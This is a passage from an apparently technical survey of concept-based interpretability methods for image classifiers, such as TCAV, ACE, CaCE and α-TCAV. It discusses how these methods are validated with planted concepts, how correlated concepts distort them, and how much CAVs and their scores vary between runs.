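A penalty keeps most entries of the matrix *M* at zero. If the predicted amounts of a concept correlate strongly with the actual amounts on new images, the second network contains similar information. If they don't, RSVC produces three collages. The first shows the patches where the concept is strongest, the second shows patches where the prediction was much too low, and the third those where it was much too high. Each collage uses at most one patch per photograph, and the second and third leave out the ten strongest examples to avoid repeating the first.

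Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC on two networks trained to recognise birds. They pasted a small pink square into some of the photographs. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one species, the common eider, so it was a useful clue. For the second, it appeared on half of the images of every species, so it did not help tell them apart. RSVC found a concept in the first network whose strongest patches contained the pink square, and the second network could not predict it (correlation about zero). The collage of images for which the prediction was too low also showed pink squares, while the collage for which it was too high showed background.

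A less artificial example compares a ResNet50 and a small vision transformer on the class "barbell". The strongest patches for one ResNet50 concept showed hands lifting barbells. A linear model predicted the concept's strength from one layer of the transformer, and its predictions were too high for weight plates and too low for people and hands near gym equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. But the test covers only what can be predicted linearly from that layer, so the information could be present in another form or layer.

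The researchers also gave the first and third barbell collages to ChatGPT-4o and asked it to describe their similarities and differences. It described the first as people doing strength training and the third as gym equipment with fewer people, which was close to the researchers' own description. A language model could make it practical to compare hundreds of collages, but it is given only the selected images. It can confirm that one collage contains more people, but it can't show that people are what the two networks represent differently.

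## Experiments in which the right answer is known or can be forced

The pink squares on the bird photographs were a good test of RSVC because the researchers had pasted them in and knew which network could be expected to use them. Nobody knows in advance which concepts an ordinary network uses. To get a known answer, researchers either build the training data so that a network has to rely on a certain concept, or change the images and see how the prediction changes.

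### Captions on photographs

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the photographs with different rates of wrong words. In the cleanest version, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab", so a network could learn to classify the picture by the word and ignore the vehicle. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word such as "rabbit" instead.

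The researchers measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out what it had learned. A network that relied on captions should do badly on these, and one that relied on the photographs should do about as well as before. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept, using photographs of the class as examples, and for a caption concept, using captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

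For cabs, accuracy without captions and the image concept's TCAV score were both high at every noise level. A method that always gave the image concept a high score would also have passed this test. The cucumber results are more informative because the networks sometimes relied on the caption for that class. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy without them rose, and so did the image concept's TCAV score.

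This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from four networks, and Kim and colleagues plot the results for cabs and cucumbers only. They also acknowledge that their ground truth is approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify an image from the photograph alone, but a network that can do so might still follow a wrong caption when there is one. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by adding the caption "zebra" to a photograph of a cab.

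### Concepts that occur together

Kim and colleagues could vary the captions independently of the photographs. In most image collections, concepts come in bundles. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a bicycle classifier trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars usually appear together. If editing out the cars leaves the bicycle score unchanged, the classifier doesn't rely on cars, however often the two appear together. They define the causal concept effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

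$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

where *f(I)* is the probability that the classifier gives for image *I*, and *do(C = 1)* means that someone puts the concept into the image and leaves everything else as it was. If adding a car raises the average probability of "bicycle" from 0.50 to 0.53, the effect is 0.03.

Their simplest test uses images of a single red or green bar, which a small network has to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and changing a bar's colour did not change the prediction. The causal effect of colour was therefore 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible.

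Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted TCAV's results. This could have happened if the green examples came from the same biased collection. Nine in ten of them would then have shown vertical bars, and a CAV trained on them would point towards "vertical" as well as "green".

They also tried a more realistic version, pasting an object cut from a photograph, such as a dog, onto pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose these classes because the two are easy to confuse. When classes were easy to tell apart, the network ignored the object.

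| Images | Share with the concept, by class | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 90% and 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

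Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overstates the importance of correlated concepts, but the last two columns are on different scales. The causal effect is a change in probability, while the TCAV score does not reflect the size of an effect. To avoid this problem, *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for text classifiers, uses the sensitivities themselves instead of counting the positive ones, and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1 before comparing them with causal effects.

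TCAV puts the four networks in the right order for the rooms, but its error on the bars is more serious. It gave a score of 1.00 to a network that ignored colour and 0.96 to one for which colour changed the probability by 0.47. Because this order is wrong, no rescaling of the scores can make them agree with the changes in probability.

For most photographs, nobody can change one concept and keep everything else the same. Goyal and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw images from a concept label, a class label and a list of numbers describing everything else. They use it to draw each image with and without the concept, then compare the classifier's outputs. For the rooms, this method estimated effects of 0.65 and 0.15, where the true effects were 0.69 and 0.13. A variant that starts from a real image was less reliable. In one of the bar tests,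 it estimated an effect of 0.04 where the true effect was 0.39.

The weakness of this approach is that the autoencoder learns from the same biased images as the classifier, so it may draw a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a meaningless random label has almost none. In a test with coloured digits, the random label's effect was 0.003. They stress that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

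### Elements, a dataset of coloured shapes

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) study correlated concepts in a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image contains four objects. In the simple version, an object has one of three colours, four shapes and three textures. Every combination of two or three properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", which makes 69 classes, and one image can belong to several. A network can't classify all 69 classes accurately without representing colour, shape and texture separately, so the researchers know which concepts should matter for each class.

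#### Entanglement

The dataset had three versions. In the first, every combination of properties was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

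CAVs for colours that exclude each other pointed partly in opposite directions. The CAV for "red" therefore also meant "not green" and "not blue". This effect was weaker in a larger version of the dataset with six colours.

The entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles" in the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second version, "red" also had high scores. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably doesn't use red to recognise striped triangles and that the high score for "red" is misleading.

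The score would certainly mislead someone who took it to mean that striped triangles have to be red. But perfect accuracy is weak evidence that the network ignores colour. In this version everything red is a triangle, so a network could treat red as evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. A more direct test would be to turn a blue striped triangle red and measure the change in the logit, as Goyal and colleagues do with their bars.

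The high score could come from the example images even if the network keeps colour and shape apart. Nicolson and colleagues built the examples of "red" from combinations that occur in the dataset, so in the second version they showed only red triangles. No classifier could separate colour from shape using those. Adding red squares to the examples would help to settle this, although the network would never have seen one in training.

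#### Disagreement between layers

A TCAV score describes one layer, and an analyst who computes only one has to hope that the others would agree. Nicolson and colleagues define what exact agreement would require. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns an earlier layer's activation $a_1$ into a later layer's activation $a_2$. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

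Moving the earlier activation along its CAV must have the same result as moving the later activation along its own. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if *f* is linear, or linear plus a function that repeats exactly with each step of $v_1$.

The ReLU step that many image networks use is enough to break this rule. Adding 1 to an activation value of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to a value of −2 gives −1, so the output stays at 0. The same change therefore alters the later activation for one image and not for the other, so no single $v_2$ can match both.

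Exact consistency across layers was therefore unlikely. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs for "striped" in different layers were more consistent with each other than CAVs trained on random images, but less consistent than the best vectors the researchers could find by optimisation. Even those vectors were not perfectly consistent.

For someone using TCAV, it matters more whether the effect changes sign between layers. In Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both. A cross is not evidence for a solid red square, so the positive result looks wrong. In the ResNet50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but results from earlier layers suggested that the two classes were not sensitive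 to stripes.

To measure how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues count the layers where the concept's TCAV score is above the average score of random CAVs. If this is true of $L_+$ out of *L* layers, the consistency score is

$$S = \left|2\left(\frac{L_+}{L} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

With eight layers, *S* is 1 if all have the same sign, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly. *S* averaged 0.841 over 690 pairs of a class and a concept in Elements, and 0.868 over 96 pairs in the ResNet50, so on average about 92% of layers in Elements and 93% in the ResNet50 shared the majority sign. If the signs of eight layers were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, *S* would average about 0.27.

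Agreement was much worse for some pairs. About 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% of those in the ResNet50 scored 0.5 or less, so at least a quarter of their layers disagreed with the majority. Neighbouring layers also perform similar computations, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

Scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly match the CAV for "car" at each layer. The images contained box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones. The researchers suspect that CAVs with the same name capture different parts of a concept in different layers, in which case their TCAV scores measure slightly different things.

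#### Position in the image

A convolutional layer has a separate set of values for each position in the image, and so does any CAV trained on it. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position, which they call its spatial norm:

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_d v_{ijd}^2}$$

Here *i* and *j* give the row and column, and *d* runs over the channels. If a position's entries in the CAV are 3 and 4, its norm is 5. If both are 0, that position cannot affect the concept sensitivity. A map of these norms shows which parts of the image the CAV depends on.

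When the researchers used examples with stripes only on the left, the resulting CAV had large norms on the left and norms near zero elsewhere. They then trained a network on classes defined partly by position. For "striped triangles on the left", the CAVs for "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" had high scores, as they should, while the scores of their right-hand counterparts often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The ordinary CAVs for "striped" and "triangle" also had high scores, but these scores alone would not have shown that position mattered.

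The same effect could mislead someone who doesn't notice that the concept is always in the centre of the photographs they collect. Their score would describe the network's response to the concept in the centre, but its name wouldn't mention position.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, checking whether the CAVs of related concepts are similar in the expected ways, and plotting spatial norms. They think CAVs remain useful despite the three properties. Similarities between CAVs can reveal associations in the data or the network, and CAVs for different positions can test whether a network treats an object the same way wherever it appears. But the recommended checks are better at finding problems than solving them. For example, when layers of a skin-cancer network disagreed about the influence of a ruler in the photograph, the researchers could not draw a conclusion.

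### Removing, adding and pasting ACE's concepts

ACE looks for concepts in networks where nobody knows the correct explanation, so Ghorbani and colleagues tested it by changing the images. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from the 100 classes studied, cut them into patches of several sizes, and assigned each patch to the concept with the most similar examples. They then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores, and plotted random and reversed orders for comparison.

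Adding the five most important concepts brought accuracy to "within 80%" of the original, which presumably means about 80% of it. Removing the same five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

In another test, they made 100 images per class, each by pasting examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. The paper gives the rate expected by chance as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%, which is still far below these rates.

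#### Are the altered images a fair test?

ACE removes a concept by painting its patches grey. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to such tests because it is unclear what counts as removing a concept without affecting others, and because the altered images may be so unlike real photographs that the network's response to them means little.

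Both objections apply to ACE. A round grey hole where a wheel used to be still shows that something round was there. Because ACE cuts each image into patches several times, every pixel belongs to several patches, which may be assigned to different concepts. Removing "wheel" could therefore remove part of "car door" as well. Removing concepts that cover a large area will also do more damage, whatever they depict. Comparing the results with those from removing concepts in random order doesn't correct for this unless the concepts cover similar areas.

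The pasted images look even less natural, but their strangeness should make the result that Ghorbani and colleagues report harder to obtain. If a network fails on an image full of grey holes, the holes themselves may be the cause. But scattered patches on a blank background are unlikely to lead a network to choose "zebra" out of 1,000 classes unless the patches contain enough evidence for a zebra. The pasting test is therefore the more convincing of the two for the classes where it succeeded. Where it failed, the cause could be that the concepts were insufficient or that the images were too strange.

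A successful pasting test doesn't show what evidence the network used. ACE's largest patches can contain most of an object, so the network may have recognised a shape as well as a texture. Comparing the results with those for patches from the lowest-ranked concepts of the same class would also have been a harder test than comparing them with chance. The test shows that the top concepts are sufficient, but not that they are necessary, as the definition of importance that Ghorbani and colleagues started from requires.

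Researchers still use such tests to compare methods, but the results depend on the details of the test. *ConEx* (2026) reports concept insertion scores of 31.0 for ACE and 30.2 for ICE on a vision transformer, whereas Bhusal and colleagues found that ICE did far better than ACE on ResNet-34. Both results may be correct, since the networks and procedures differ, but neither shows which method generally describes networks better.

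#### Testing the tests

Kumar and Ahuja look for a measure of faithfulness that gives the right answer in cases where the answer is known. The final layer of a classifier is linear, so its weights are a perfect explanation of what it does. They treat each class's weights as a concept vector together with an importance, then randomize the importances, and finally randomize the vectors too. A good measure should give the original explanation a perfect score and the randomized ones progressively worse scores.

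ICE's original measure checks whether reconstructed activations lead to the same predictions. It doesn't use the importances, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random. A measure from another method, ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to reconstruct the activations. In one version of this measure, agreement with the classifier's predictions was 9% for the perfect explanation and 98% for the completely random one.

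Their own measure, SURF, predicts each class's logit by simply adding up the amounts of its concepts, weighted by importance:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_{ik}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the amount of concept *k* for class *i* and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance. SURF compares these predictions with the network's real output for all classes. It passed the test, though this is not surprising, since the perfect explanation has the same linear form that SURF uses.

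Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven concept discovery methods, not including ACE, on a ResNet50 with five concepts per class. One of their error measures is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes. It was 0.88 for CRAFT, 0.63 for ICE, 0.38 for HU-MCD and 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. ICE's explanation had the same top class as the network for 99% of images, but most of its other probabilities were badly wrong.

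Kumar and Ahuja's conclusion that none of the methods is faithful is too harsh for methods that explain one class at a time. CRAFT and ICE learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, but SURF also applies those concepts to images of every other class. Kumar and Ahuja name this as one reason for the large errors. Still, the results show that a set of "zebra" concepts may describe how a network handles zebras without explaining why it gives horses a low zebra logit.

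### From planted concepts to ordinary networks

A method can pass a planted-concept test without having found the concept. In the test with generated birds, every kind of CAV gave an ideal result on ResNet18, but when Pahde and colleagues mapped the sensitivity over the image, it was not well localised on the defining parts. Their measure treats a score of 0 as ideal, as well as a score of 1, even though 0 means that the part counts against its own class. The CAVs came from ResNet18's last convolutional layer. If only linear steps follow that layer, the score can only be 0 or 1, so any vector would pass, including a random one. Testing random vectors in the same way would show whether this happened.

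Even a sound test usually makes the concept easy to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class it was planted in. They counted a network as relying on the signal if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

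TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts directly, but it was less effective for the blur. They also considered an analyst who doesn't know about the signal and can only compare explanations of ordinary images. None of the methods they tried, including TCAV, would let this analyst reliably distinguish the two kinds of network.

These successes are good evidence that TCAV can find a visible concept when the network relies on it heavily and the analyst already suspects it. Ordinary networks often don't meet all of these conditions. Many probably fall between the 10% and 85% limits that Adebayo and colleagues set, where a concept influences some predictions and not others. Researchers who plant a concept can also produce the same image with and without it, whereas someone who collects photographs of stripes will also get fabric, animals and fences. TCAV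 therefore probably succeeds more often on planted concepts than on ordinary ones.

The failures are more likely to carry over to photographs, because concepts in photographs are often correlated. Some of the planted correlations were extreme, such as a colour that appeared on only one shape. But a split of 60% to 40% was enough to give colour a TCAV score of 0.76 in a network that ignored it, and many pairs of concepts in photographs are more strongly correlated than that. When a correlated concept gets a high score, it is worth editing the concept out of some images, if possible, to see whether the prediction changes.

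## Whether the same analysis gives the same score twice

Two people can run TCAV on the same network, with the same pictures of stripes and zebras, and get different scores, because each draws their own random images for comparison and a different draw gives a different CAV. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would turn a positive influence into none. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure many times to deal with this. Recent theory explains how much the scores vary, but researchers disagree about whether averaging over many runs is the best remedy.

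### How much the vector varies

The calculation is simplest for the difference of means. Suppose we keep the concept images fixed and draw *N* random images independently. Averaging *N* independent numbers divides their variance by *N*, and this applies to every entry of the average activation. If we measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its entries, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

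where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the individual activation values among random images. Ten times as many random images give a tenth of the variance.

Logistic regression has no such simple formula, so Wenkmann and Garreau study what happens as *N* grows without limit while the number of concept images stays the same. This matches common practice, since a Broden concept has about 50 examples on average and random photographs are almost free. They make four assumptions:

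- Random images surround the average concept activation, so that some of them lie in every direction from it.
- As random images come to outnumber concept images, the classifier's constant term falls at a matching rate.
- The classifier's weights $\beta_N$ settle on some fixed vector $\beta_\infty$.
- Extremely large activations are rare enough.

Under these assumptions, they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_\beta)$$

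For large *N*, the CAV is therefore scattered around its limit in a bell-shaped cloud. Given one further technical condition, the cloud's variance shrinks as 1/*N*. Convergence is already part of the third assumption, so the theorem adds the speed of convergence and the shape of the scatter. The equations for the limit depend on the concept images only through their number and their average, so with enough random images, logistic regression ignores how the concept images differ from one another, as the difference of means always does.

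They tested the theory with *N* between 10 and 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, each from a new random sample, measured how much the 50 varied, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The data were ImageNet photographs with Broden concepts, a table of personal details for predicting income, film reviews, and images paired with text. In each case they fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the variance that would remain however large *N* became. The fitted curves for a middle layer of ResNet50 give these values:

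| Method | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A variance that fell as 1/*N* would be 30 times smaller with 300 images than with 10. The actual variance is about 21 times smaller for the difference of means, 7 times for logistic regression and only 1.6 times for the SVM. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/*N* for every method, which seems to overstate the decline for the SVM. Their theorem for the SVM also concerns very large *N*, and 300 images may be too few for it to apply. The difference of means is the most stable of the three methods here, and it also gave better directions in the tests by Pahde and colleagues.

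Random images are only half of the problem, because someone else might have collected different pictures of stripes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets as random. For the difference of means they obtain

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

with one term for the $n_C$ concept images and one for the $n_N$ random images. If both groups vary equally and we have 50 of each, raising the number of random images to 500 lowers the total variance by 45%. No number of random images can lower it by more than half. Wenkmann and Garreau confirm in a separate experiment that adding concept images makes the vector more stable too.

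### Why the score can keep varying

The variance of an image's sensitivity also falls as 1/*N*, but the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. In the example with five zebras, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if another random sample turns the CAV slightly, from (1, 0) to (0.995, 0.1), because the third image's sensitivity then rises from −0.05 to about 0.04.

Wenkmann and Garreau call images like the third one borderline points. Suppose that an image would have the sensitivity μ if we could compute the CAV from unlimited data, and that with *N* images the estimate is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ/√*N*. The probability of a positive vote is then

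$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. It is 0.5 at *t* = 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The variance of the vote is *p*(1 − *p*). When μ is exactly zero, the vote is a coin flip for every *N*, and its variance stays at 0.25, the largest value possible for any score between 0 and 1.

Few images will have an underlying sensitivity of exactly zero, but a small sensitivity can have nearly the same effect. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 1, the probability of a positive vote is 57% at *N* = 300 and 84% at *N* = 10,000, and passes 99.9% only at around *N* = 100,000. The variance of the score would eventually fall in such a case, but only with larger samples than people normally use. This is why Wenkmann and Garreau often see the variance drop at first and then level off.

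Using more zebra photographs doesn't solve the problem, since all the votes depend on the same CAV. Suppose 20 out of 100 zebras are borderline. If their votes were independent coin flips, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If one small rotation of the CAV flips all 20 together, the standard deviation is 0.1. The problem is most extreme at the last hidden layer, where the score can usually only be 0 or 1, and a neutral concept scores 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half.

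How much this matters depends on the data. Wenkmann and Garreau write that the score's variance stays roughly constant in most settings, but in the ResNet50 results above, the standard deviation fell from about 0.07 to between 0.02 and 0.06. An uncertainty of that size wouldn't change most conclusions about stripes and zebras. For SVM vectors on the income data, Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves level off at a standard deviation between 0.23 and 0.31, so we can learn very little from a single score there.

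### Replacing the vote with a smooth score

In α-TCAV, Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how certain the sign is. If image *i* has the sensitivity $S_i$ and the uncertainty $\tau_i$, the score for a class of *m* images is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where κ sets how sharply the score responds to the sign. A very large κ brings back the ordinary vote, and a κ near zero gives every image 0.5.

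The uncertainty $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation that the sensitivity would have if we drew new example images. For the difference of means, we can calculate it without training any further vectors. We take the dot product of the image's gradient with the activation of every concept image and every random image, and compute the variance of these numbers in each group. Then

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\text{variance among concept images}}{n_C} + \frac{\text{variance among random images}}{n_N}$$

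If the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups and each group has 50 images, $\tau_i$ is 0.1. It usually differs between images because their gradients differ, but to keep the example simple we can use 0.1 for all five zebras, with κ = 1:

| Zebra image | Sensitivity, first CAV | Smooth vote | Sensitivity, second CAV | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
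| 3 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| **Score** | | **0.63** | | **0.72** |

The ordinary score rose by 0.20, and the smooth score rose by 0.09. Most of the change in the smooth score still comes from image 3, but its vote moves from "probably negative" to "probably positive" instead of from 0 to 1.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of κ. With κ = 1, each smooth vote is the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. The 0.31 for image 3 means a 31% chance that more data would show a positive influence.

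The other value is κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), which imitates the average over *s* separate runs. In the batch method, we divide the example images at random into *s* batches, train a CAV on each, and average the resulting TCAV scores. The result depends partly on how we divide the images. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, if the CAVs are normally distributed and we know their covariance, this value of κ gives exactly the average over all the batch results that are compatible with the combined vector. The resulting score therefore has the same expected value as the batch method's and can't have a larger variance. For *s* = 5, κ is 0.5, and the score in our example moves only from 0.63 to 0.68.

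Smoothing doesn't remove the levelling-off for a truly neutral image. Under their model, the variance of such an image's vote is the same for every sample size with all of these methods:

| Method | Variance of a neutral image's vote | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote, one CAV | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Smooth vote, κ = 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Average of five batches | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Smooth vote, κ = 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.18 |

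As the sample grows, $\tau_i$ shrinks along with the random error in the sensitivity, so their ratio varies as much as before. With κ = 1, a neutral image is equally likely to get any vote between 0 and 1. This is correct behaviour for a probability, but it means that neutral concepts won't reliably score close to 0.5.

The smooth score also considers the size of a sensitivity only relative to its uncertainty, so with enough data, a tiny positive influence gets a vote close to 1, as in ordinary TCAV. The average sensitivity, which changes from 0.19 to 0.22 in the example, shows how large an influence is. Its variance falls as 1/*N* without levelling off because it doesn't reduce each sensitivity to its sign.

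#### Results on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and three trained networks. They used totals of 40, 160 and 400 example images and drew 250 new samples for each setting. The smooth score with κ = 0.5 closely followed the average of five batches and varied less. Ordinary TCAV varied the most. Its variance, like that of every other method, still fell as the sample grew, though more slowly than 1/*N*, so borderline images evidently didn't dominate these class scores.

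Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. With κ = 1, the smooth score put them in almost the same order as ordinary TCAV, and with κ = 0.5 it put them in almost the same order as the batch average. Someone who only wants to know which attributes matter most for a species would therefore gain little from smoothing.

To check accuracy, the researchers determined the correct sign using reference CAVs computed from a larger, separate set of images. The first reference vector was the difference between all images with an attribute and all those without it. Some attributes are common in certain species and rare in others, so this difference can partly reflect the species. The second reference vector corrected for this by comparing images within each species and then averaging over species. The score with κ = 1 agreed best with the first reference, while κ = 0.5 generally agreed better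 with the second.

As the samples got larger, the error of some smooth scores relative to the balanced reference rose slightly. More data made the CAV a more precise estimate of the plain difference, which was not the direction that the balanced reference measured. Making a CAV more stable doesn't remove a second concept from it, and $\tau_i$ doesn't include the error this causes.

### One large sample or many small ones

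For bias correction and other uses that need a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible. For stable TCAV scores, they recommend many runs with a modest number of random images each. The average of *s* independent scores has 1/*s* the variance of a single score, even when borderline images keep the variance of each score high. When they divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs, the average varied less with more runs. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the images for one vector and then computing the smooth score.

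Wenkmann and Garreau judge a method by how much its result changes when someone repeats the analysis. By that standard alone, a method that always returned 0.5 would be perfect. Dividing a fixed number of images among more runs moves the score toward 0.5, because each vector becomes noisier. For example, if an image's underlying sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when we use all the images for one vector, its expected vote is 0.98 with that one vector, 0.81 with five batches and 0.61 with fifty. The average over fifty batches is very stable, but it makes a fairly clear influence look weak.

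Schnoor and colleagues also count this bias. Their version with κ = 1/√(*s* − 1) has the same bias as the batch method and at most the same variance, so under their assumptions splitting the sample has no statistical advantage. However, the guarantee requires the true covariance, and they acknowledge that it may not hold exactly with an estimate. For the difference of means, $\tau_i$ depends only on the variances of two lists of numbers, so 50 images per group should be enough for a reasonable estimate. An SVM has no equally simple formula, and an analyst might have to train many vectors to estimate the uncertainty, which would save much less computation.

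The two papers also divide the images differently. In the experiments by Wenkmann and Garreau, as in the usual TCAV procedure, every run uses all the concept images and only the random images change. Schnoor and colleagues divide both sets among the batches. With 50 pictures of stripes and five batches, each vector would use only ten of the pictures, so the batch method looks noisier than the usual procedure in their comparison.

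Random images are rarely scarce, so someone with ImageNet can add runs without using fewer images in each, limited only by computing time. Schnoor and colleagues agree that this lowers the variance without increasing the bias. But the runs all share the same concept images, so their average approaches the score for that set, and the spread between runs understates the uncertainty in the result. The uncertainty in α-TCAV includes the concept images, which seems a better reason to prefer it than the modest reduction in variance.

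For ordinary TCAV scores, many runs are better than one, as long as each run has enough images. An analyst who uses the difference of means and can calculate $\tau_i$ should do at least as well with one vector and a smooth score.

### What the significance test can miss

With enough runs, even a very small difference from 0.5 can be significant in the t-test that Kim and colleagues apply to the repeated scores. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a significance threshold of 2.5%, the difference needed falls from about 0.17 with 10 runs to 0.006 with 5,000. An analyst who does more runs will therefore find more significant concepts in the same network.

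A more serious problem is that the concept images stay the same in every run. Suppose we pick 50 random photographs, call them a concept, and compare them with 50 new random photographs in each of 500 runs. At a layer where every image has the same gradient, each run gives a score of 0 or 1. If the concept's average activation happens to lie one standard error from the overall average, in the direction that raises the logit, about 84% of the runs will give 1. Across such made-up concepts, the average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It will differ significantly from 0.5 for about nine in ten of them, although the test should make this mistake for only one in forty. At layers where the gradients differ, the cause remains but the effect should be weaker.

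Several researchers compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs for each concept and train the random ones on pairs of random image sets. They use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, with a threshold of 1%. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) and the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* use similar control groups. The chapter also advises checking that the scores meet the assumptions of the t-test. It corrects for the number of concepts tested, whereas Kim and colleagues always divide the threshold by 2, however many concepts they test.

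Comparing a concept's score with those of random CAVs helps when 0.5 is the wrong baseline. If a fifth of a class's images had a sensitivity of exactly zero whatever the CAV, random CAVs would score 0.4 on average, and almost any concept would look harmful when compared with 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues find that the random average is often very close to 0.5, so this correction may rarely matter. It also doesn't fix the larger problem, because the made-up concept above would still have an average far from the random average, and a t-test would still treat its 500 runs as 500 independent pieces of evidence.

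Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the example images, train a CAV on the shuffled labels, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose score is at least as far from neutral as the real one:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffled CAVs with } |T - 0.5| \ge |T_C - 0.5|}{\text{number of shuffled CAVs}}$$

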